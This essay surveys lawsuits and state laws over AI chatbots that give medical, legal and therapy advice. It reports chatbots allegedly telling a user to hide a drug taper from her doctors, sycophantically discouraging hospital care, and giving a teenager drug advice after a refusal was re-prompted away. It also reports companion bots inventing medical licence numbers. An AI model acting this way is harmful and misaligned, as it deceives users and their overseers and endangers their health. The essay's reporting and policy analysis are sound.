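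Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for tapering the drug and was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also allege that it advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

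In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT that he says nearly killed him. He had asked it about worsening symptoms for months. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it told him this was "not something dangerous", and it called his decision to stay at home "a form of worship". It also allegedly urged him to stay in his recliner. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs). Doctors said sitting still had probably made it worse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

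Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks that ChatGPT attributed to something else. This account comes from a press release by his lawyers, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, which naturally presents the conversations in the worst light. His claims against OpenAI include negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. The company also objected that it is too simple to treat chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions."

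The family of Sam Nelson had already sued in May, though some reports described this later case as the first suit over medical advice from a general chatbot. Nelson, 19, asked ChatGPT about recreational drugs. His mother and stepfather allege that it suggested the sedative Xanax for nausea from kratom, a supplement with opioid-like effects, and did not warn him that the combination could kill. He died of an overdose.

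OpenAI called the death "heartbreaking" and pointed out that ChatGPT had at first refused to give any guidance on substance abuse and gave it only after further prompts, according to ABC15's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*. The company probably meant this as a defence, but it also shows that the assistant had a restriction on this subject and that a teenager got past it by asking again.

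The Nelson family accuses OpenAI of defective design, negligence and unlicensed medical practice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family also sued under a California law that bars AI from giving the impression that medical advice comes from a licensed person. The family argues that ChatGPT's detailed personal advice violated OpenAI's own safety measures.

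Other suits concern mental health. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment and that this led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The problem in cases like his may have little to do with medical knowledge, since a chatbot could describe every treatment for bipolar disorder accurately and still agree with a patient's delusions.

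Nelson and Winters both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, the model was notoriously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says newer safeguards recognise some high-risk prompts and direct users to professional help. Nelson's mother replied that the company had also said GPT-4o was safe. She has a point, because neither model had independent approval that the public could rely on.

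An exam would probably not have caught the behaviour these families describe. Even GPT-4o was good at naming likely conditions when the Oxford researchers tested it without users. Winters and Wan's parents allege failures that developed over weeks or months of conversations with someone who wanted reassurance. To catch such failures, a test would have to include very long conversations with a simulated patient who keeps pressing for permission to avoid the hospital.

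### What a case can prove

Doctors have also published case reports. In the best known, from 2025, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which has been rare for decades, and stayed three weeks. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

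A case like this shows that a harm can happen and roughly how. That is useful for writing tests, since a regulator could now ask every assistant about bromide. One well-documented case is also enough to refute a company's claim that its product never gives such advice.

The handful of lawsuits so far can't establish how often the harm happens. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If 200 million people asked one question a week, that would be about 10 billion questions a year. One death for every 10 million questions would mean 1,000 deaths a year, and one for every billion would mean ten. Both are consistent with the few lawsuits filed, since most families would never read the conversation or think of suing.

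The public is even less likely to hear about good outcomes. Suppose that 90,000 people with a blood clot describe their symptoms to an assistant in a year, and it correctly sends 99% of them to hospital. It would wrongly reassure 900 people, and a few of those might sue. The other 89,100 would have no reason to tell a court or a journalist, and many would credit the hospital. Nobody could distinguish this assistant from one that got half of the cases wrong by looking at the lawsuits alone.

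It is also hard to tell from a single case what would have happened otherwise. Sudden death in epilepsy can happen to people who take their drugs as prescribed, although uncontrolled seizures make it more likely. If ChatGPT had refused to help, Wan might have asked her doctor for a safer plan, or she might have stopped the drug by herself all at once, which is usually more dangerous than tapering it. But she apparently had doctors and hid the change from them, so the argument that a restriction would cut off someone's only source of help looks weak in her case.

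Hospitals could produce better evidence without waiting for the courts. Emergency departments could ask every patient with a clot whether they had consulted an assistant and what it told them to do, then compare how long users and non-users waited before coming in. This would still miss patients who died at home, but it would at least count those who came in on an assistant's advice.

### Legal advice and invented citations

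Bad legal advice can harm the opposing party. In ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT pushed a woman to breach a settlement over disability benefits. She then filed dozens of motions that, according to Nippon, "serve no legitimate legal or procedural purpose". The insurer had to deal with them although it never used ChatGPT, which makes this a clearer example of harm to third parties than most medical ones. The woman did have access to a professional, as she had also asked her own lawyer to reopen the case.

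Courts face a related problem with citations to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or suspected that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The database passed 1,000 entries in the first half of 2026, and more than half involved people without a lawyer.

That count is a minimum, because it includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. It is also tiny compared with the millions of civil cases that American courts receive each year. People without lawyers predictably make up a large share of the entries, since they have no legal database to check citations against and are the most likely to need an assistant. But lawyers account for hundreds of entries, so a rule that let only professionals use legal AI would leave much of the problem in place.

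Nobody has a comparable count of the filings that AI improved. Databases of errors don't include the tenant who met a deadline because an assistant mentioned it. Invented citations are also unusually easy to find, since the other side only has to look them up. Wrong advice about which defence to raise could do more damage and go unnoticed.

### The restrictions that developers impose themselves

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but OpenAI's head of health AI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. The policy restricts what people may do with ChatGPT, such as selling its legal advice to others, rather than what ChatGPT will tell them. It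 may help OpenAI in court, but it does not protect users who follow bad advice.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required businesses that used its Claude models to offer the public medical or legal advice to have a qualified professional review the advice first, and to disclose the use of AI. This review is close to the supervision that some states require of human assistants. But someone who asks Claude the same question directly gets no such review, so the policy is strictest for the specialised products that might be better designed to give such advice.

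OpenAI also launched a separate health product, ChatGPT Health, in early 2026 after working with doctors. It lets people upload their medical records. According to The Next Web, a study published in February found that the tool often gave poor advice, especially in emergencies. The ordinary assistant still answers health questions, so the separate product isn't really a gate.

This also weakens one of the remedies the plaintiffs want. Winters has asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe, and the Nelson family wants OpenAI to pause its health products. In effect, they are asking a judge to impose a competence test. But Winters had his embolism about six months before ChatGPT Health existed. If a court closed the health product and left the ordinary assistant alone, people in his position could still have the same conversation, but the assistant would lack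 the access to their records that might improve its answer.

Only refusals, among these restrictions, act on the answer itself, and Nelson's case suggests they can fail easily. They also have a drawback that doesn't show up in lawsuits. An assistant that refuses all questions about mixing drugs will refuse someone who has already mixed them and wants to know whether to call an ambulance. It would be safer to withhold doses but still warn about dangerous combinations. Companies could publish how often their assistants refuse, how often users then get the answer anyway, and how many leave with neither an answer nor a referral.

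OpenEvidence gives full access only to clinicians whose credentials it has checked, and OpenAI does the same with ChatGPT for Clinicians. A doctor can catch some errors that a patient would miss, so the restriction probably makes each answer safer. But patients who can't use these products ask a general assistant instead. ChatGPT for Clinicians did much better on HealthBench Professional than its underlying model alone. That test uses clinicians' tasks, so the gap may be smaller for patients' questions, but if it isn't, people without a doctor are getting the weaker system.

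## Laws and lawsuits that restrict AI advice

Judges may take years to decide the injury suits over ChatGPT. Meanwhile, state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The mildest rules on professional advice only stop a chatbot from claiming to be a doctor. Others ban AI therapy, and the strictest would make a company liable for the advice itself. Most of these rules are prohibitions, and apart from waivers like Utah's, a company usually can't get an exemption by showing that its system gives good advice.

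### Rules about titles

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is a form of title protection. Neither an AI system nor its advertising may indicate or imply that the system's health advice comes from a person with a health care licence. Each forbidden phrase is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the relevant profession can enforce the rule. An app called "Your AI Cardiologist" might break this law, but it could legally give the same advice if it were called "Heart Helper".

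States are adding similar rules to laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or role-play. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that bans on misrepresenting licensed professional services were common, as were crisis protocols and safeguards for children. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and those in nine other states take effect in 2027.

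A title rule helps only people who might think a doctor is behind the chatbot. Bowen Wan and Scott Winters apparently knew they were talking to software, so it probably wouldn't have helped them.

### Bans on AI therapy

Nevada and Illinois passed the first bans in 2025. Nevada's AB 406 forbids companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. Violators can be fined up to $15,000. Therapists may still use AI for office work such as scheduling, billing and records.

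Illinois's HB 1806 lets only licensed professionals provide therapy, and they may not have an AI talk with clients in their place. An AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, and may transcribe sessions if the client consents in writing. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

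By November 2026, seven states had bans, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The other five are Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six laws on AI therapy, leaving out Colorado and Maine but including Utah. Utah's law isn't a ban, because it allows therapy chatbots that disclose they are AI and follow rules on advertising and users' data.

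The bans mostly cover products built for therapy. A company would probably break Illinois law by releasing a product like Dartmouth's Therabot to the public, even if staff watched for signs of danger. A general assistant not programmed for therapy can still talk to users about panic attacks, at least under Nevada's wording. This seems backwards if the aim is safety. A legislature could avoid the problem by exempting products that have done well in a randomised trial, as Therabot did.

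### New York's bill on substantive advice

New York has considered the broadest restriction. *Assembly Bill A6545A* (New York State Senate, 2025), from March 2025, would have barred chatbots from "providing any medical or psychological advice", including advice on whether to put ice on a sprained ankle. The bill did not mention legal advice.

A month later, the Senate's version, *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), extended the bill to legal advice and dropped the flat ban on medical advice. It would bar chatbot operators from letting their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that, if an unlicensed person gave it, would be a crime under the state's licensing laws or unauthorized practice of law. In New York, practising medicine without a licence is a felony, and wrongly using a professional title is a misdemeanour.

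The bill was therefore narrower than some headlines suggested. A chatbot could still explain what a blood test measures, because an unlicensed person may do so. But a general assistant's answers often depend on the user's own dates and symptoms, and an unlicensed person who gave such answers would risk legal penalties.

Besides law, the list of professions covers medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy, physical therapy, podiatry, optometry, psychology, social work, other mental health professions, veterinary medicine, engineering and architecture. It omits accounting, so it would not have covered bad tax advice.

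Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have protected the company, because under the neighbour test an unlicensed person who says "I'm not a lawyer" and then gives legal advice has still given legal advice. Anyone harmed could have sued for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful.

The lawyer Oliver Roberts criticized the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He points out that the bill's title referred to impersonation, but a chatbot could break the rule without pretending to be anybody. The bill also didn't define "substantive" or explain what it means to "permit" an answer, so it was unclear whether a company would be liable for every bad output or only for those it could have prevented. Roberts expected companies to cut back legal features in response, which would hurt people without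 lawyers most.

Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* makes a similar prediction about health and legal chatbots. Both are forecasts from lawyers, but the incentive is clear enough, since a company gains little from each good answer it gives for free and one bad answer could lead to a lawsuit.

The bill exempted developers that license their technology to somebody else, which would have covered OpenAI when, say, a bank built its own chatbot on OpenAI's model. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would have been liable for what ChatGPT told the public. Roberts is less convincing on this point because Roberts takes the exemption to cover ChatGPT.

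In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), its committee on AI supported the bill but had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once. It suggested starting with those where mistakes most threaten health, safety or constitutional rights, as other states had done with mental health. Lawyers would gain from less competition, so their support is unsurprising, but the suggestion is sensible because a chatbot can do far more harm by giving the wrong insulin dose than by giving bad advice on where to put a kitchen island.

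On 26 May 2026, the sponsors removed the words about substantive advice. Under the new text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a company may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Disclaimers still don't protect the company, but it isn't liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The new text also drops private suits and instead lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. That would close many start-ups but have little effect on OpenAI.

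The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists only the amendment on 26 May, although the law firm Dechert reported that the Senate passed the bill that day. On 5 June the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee without a floor vote. The Assembly's matching bill was ready for a vote by 1 June. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the end of the year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

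### One eviction notice under each rule

Suppose a tenant in New York owes rent. Her landlord must normally give her 14 days' written notice before suing, but sued after 10. She gives a general AI assistant the dates and asks what to do. The most useful answer is that the landlord seems to have sued too early and that she should raise this in her reply to the court. The table shows how the main types of rule would treat that answer if they applied where she lives.

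| Type of rule | Example | What the assistant could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Title | California's AB 489 | Everything, because the rule covers only health care. A version for law would just stop the product from calling itself an attorney |
| Therapy ban | Illinois's HB 1806 | Everything about the eviction. If she says she can't sleep for worry, a therapy app may not treat her |
| Impersonation | New York's amended bill | Everything, unless the assistant poses as a lawyer |
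| Substantive advice | New York's original bill | That landlords must give 14 days' notice, but probably not that hers failed to or what she should argue |
| Existing unauthorized-practice law | New York's Judiciary Law | Unclear, because the law speaks of people and judges would have to decide how it applies to a company's software |

Under the original bill, she could still have worked out the answer by comparing two dates. Many tenants would manage that, but someone who didn't realise that a lawsuit filed too early was a defence might not think to mention it. The rule would have blocked the part of the answer that is most useful and also most dangerous if wrong.

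### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under an existing medical licensing law written for people. Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those that others have made. It has more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he said he felt sad, empty and tired, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

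Emilie claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid medical licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or presenting themselves as authorised to do so. The state's case rests mainly on the third ban, and it argues that Emilie's use of the title "psychiatrist" and the false number were each enough to break the law. The complaint asks the court to order the company to stop and does not ask for money. The Shapiro Administration, the office of the state's governor, says it also wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

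The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. As Dechert summarises the argument, a user who has been told that a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That could be a strong defence against an injured user's claim for damages, but it is weaker here because the Act doesn't require the state to show that anybody was hurt.

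Still, fiction can't always count as unlicensed practice, since actors don't need licences to play doctors. Unlike an actor's audience, though, the investigator described his own symptoms and asked about his own treatment. A disclaimer at the edge of the screen may also be much less effective when the character, asked directly, insists that its licence is real.

The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, and its reasoning will matter more than who wins. If the judges rely on the false licence, the Act will work as a title rule for chatbots, and companies can comply by stopping their characters from claiming credentials. If they decide that offering to assess someone for depression is practising medicine, the ruling could also apply to general assistants that never claim to be doctors.

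Governor Josh Shapiro called the chatbot's information "really dangerous", but the conversation in the complaint contains no obviously dangerous advice. Emilie suggested depression, which was a reasonable response to what the investigator said. The case is about deception and provides little evidence on the quality of AI advice. Fortune (2026) notes that Kentucky had sued the same company in January. That case concerns children, and Cooley (2026) reports allegations that the company's product leads them to harm themselves.

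Other chatbots have behaved like Emilie. A reporter from the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's approach with ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, describing symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose*). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to have licences.

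Replika's chatbot said it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. After the reporter told the chatbot that it was a doctor, it made up a licence number. Under New York's amended bill, Replika's maker might argue that the reporter had deliberately got around a safeguard. The state could answer that the reporter gave only one instruction, of a kind people normally give on role-playing sites. The test was too small to show how often any of these products give false credentials, but it suggests that rules against impersonation would mainly affect role-playing sites. Most people who ask AI about their health use general assistants, which already seem to comply.

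### Unauthorized practice and legal software

Lawyers and courts were applying unauthorized-practice rules to software long before chatbots. The Texas dispute over Quicken Family Lawyer ended when the legislature passed an exemption. Elsewhere, courts have asked whether a program only records what customers enter, as a typist would, or makes legal choices for them.

In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court considered a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Customers typed in their debts and property, and the software determined where the information went and which property they could claim to keep. The court ruled that this was the unauthorized practice of law. In 2011, a federal judge in Missouri let a similar case against LegalZoom go ahead because the company did more than sell blank forms with instructions, and LegalZoom settled.

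A general assistant makes far more choices than either service. If selecting the right exemption on a bankruptcy form is legal practice, telling a tenant which defence to raise surely is too. By this reasoning, much of what assistants do for people with legal problems may already be unlawful in some states.

North Carolina reached a compromise on document services in 2016, after LegalZoom sued the state bar. A website may sell interactive legal forms if a local lawyer has reviewed each blank template and the company registers with the bar. The company must also tell customers that the form doesn't replace a lawyer's advice, and it may not disclaim liability. These conditions protect customers better than Texas's one-sentence notice. But a chatbot writes each answer from scratch, so there is no blank template for a lawyer to review. A lawyer could instead review a sample of its answers, which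 is closer to how Utah's legal sandbox works.

The Federal Trade Commission has used consumer protection law instead of licensing law. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalized in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

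Of these measures, the order comes closest to a competence test. It restricts only what DoNotPay claims, so the company can keep offering help if it advertises more modestly. The order is therefore more like certification than licensure, and users lose no access. However, it does little about a general assistant whose maker never compares it to a lawyer but whose users trust it anyway.

Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI over a large number of court filings could be the most direct test of unauthorized-practice law against an AI developer. The insurer was never ChatGPT's client, so a judge may have to decide whether someone can sue over unlicensed advice given to the other side in a dispute. Private injury suits, such as the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, could raise the same issue in medicine.

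### Free speech

Advice consists of words, and the First Amendment limits how American governments can restrict speech. How much protection professional advice gets depends on which standard a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and restricts no more speech than necessary. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs only an important reason, and the law may not burden much more speech than necessary.

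In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. It ruled that California had probably violated the Constitution by requiring pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post notices, including one about state-funded abortions. The court still allowed states to regulate professional conduct when this incidentally affects speech, as malpractice law does. For example, a state can punish a surgeon for operating without consent, even though getting consent involves speaking to the patient.

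*Upsolve, Inc. v. James* applied these ideas to the volunteers who wanted to advise people sued over debts. The Second Circuit agreed that the advice was speech but held that the licensing rule faced only intermediate scrutiny because it didn't depend on the message. The court cancelled an order that had protected the volunteers and sent the case back to the trial court.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) helps opponents of laws that restrict AI advice. Colorado had banned therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counsellor who only talked to clients challenged the ban. The court sided with the counsellor, saying that the ban restricted speech and favoured one viewpoint, because a therapist could affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. It said the lower courts should have examined the ban more strictly. Justice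 Kagan agreed with the result but thought that a rule that didn't favour a viewpoint would be a harder case.

A ban on AI legal advice would apply whatever the advice was, so a chatbot could not tell the tenant that she had a good defence or that she had none. *Upsolve* therefore seems a better guide than *Chiles*, and the state might win a challenge to the ban. But it would have to show why milder measures, such as warnings, liability for bad advice or a competence test, wouldn't work. This could be difficult because the evidence of harm from ungated assistants is mostly anecdotal. An approval scheme would be easier to defend on that point, though judges might also dislike a rule that made anyone pass an examination before speaking.

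Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as anybody's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. A company could argue instead that its users have a right to receive information. That argument seems stronger when a general assistant explains eviction law than when a chatbot character makes up a licence number.

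Rules on the titles an AI system may use are much more likely to survive a court challenge, because states have wide power to stop businesses from misleading customers. Roberts recommends such rules, and New York's amendment moved in that direction. Rules on what an AI system may do are also fairly likely to survive. Sending a prescription to a pharmacy is an act, so a state could require a test before AI prescribes a blood thinner without raising the same free-speech problem. American law therefore makes it easier to restrict AI that acts than AI that only advises, although the people in the best-known lawsuits were hurt after following advice.

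### What the laws have changed so far

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced harm or kept people from getting help. The laws are new, and the broadest proposal, New York's original bill, never took effect. The evidence so far is a handful of enforcement actions and anecdotes.

One anecdote supports the worry about access. After Illinois passed its ban, the company behind Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped offering it there. In a message to visitors from Illinois, the company complained that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots alone. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody knows whether its would-be users found a therapist, asked ChatGPT or gave up.

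A researcher could cheaply test whether each new law makes AI assistants refuse more often. They could send the same questions about depression to the leading assistants from Illinois and from neighbouring Indiana, before and after the law takes effect. If refusals rose from 5% to 10% in Illinois but stayed at 5% in Indiana, about 430 questions per state would usually be enough to detect the difference. It would be harder to find out whether people were better off. Researchers could compare calls to crisis lines and emergency visits in the two states, but a change might be too small to detect because only some residents use AI for therapy.

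McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that tech companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some key products. If they succeed, the rules may apply to small therapy and companion apps but not to the assistants most people use. This would be the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described, but by AI companies instead of doctors.

### Europe, Britain and Washington

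The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use. It classes software as high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules. AI that helps judges research and apply the law is also high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must meet standards for accuracy, data and human oversight. A chatbot that advises a tenant isn't classed as high-risk, but its provider must ensure users know they are talking to AI. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't require a test of medical or legal competence. A general assistant in Paris therefore doesn't need separate approval for each field it advises on, much like one in New York.

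Britain has weaker restrictions on what unlicensed people may do. In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, and only certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone or speaking for them in court, need authorisation. British medical law also relies heavily on protecting titles, so a person without a licence may treat a cold but may not pretend to be a registered doctor. New York's neighbour test would forbid far less in Britain, because an unlicensed neighbour may legally do more there.

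In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees most English lawyers, authorised an AI law firm, Garfield.Law, to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client must approve each step, the AI may not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work. The public can still ask any general AI assistant about a debt. An American state would find it harder to license an AI firm while leaving general assistants free to give such advice, because its unauthorized-practice law may already forbid unlicensed legal advice.

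Congress could override state rules, but its members have disagreed about whether to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national standard. The order leaves those laws in force unless a judge strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

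States have kept legislating. In June 2026, New York's lawmakers approved limits on how chatbots talk to children about mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). In October, Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) described the state's new restrictions on companion chatbots as broader than earlier ones.

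Even a federal law blocking state AI regulation might not protect companies from suits like Pennsylvania's, because the Medical Practice Act doesn't mention AI and states have long decided who may practise medicine and law. If Congress overrode only laws aimed at AI, it could cancel Illinois's fairly specific ban and leave companies facing older, vaguer rules written without software in mind.
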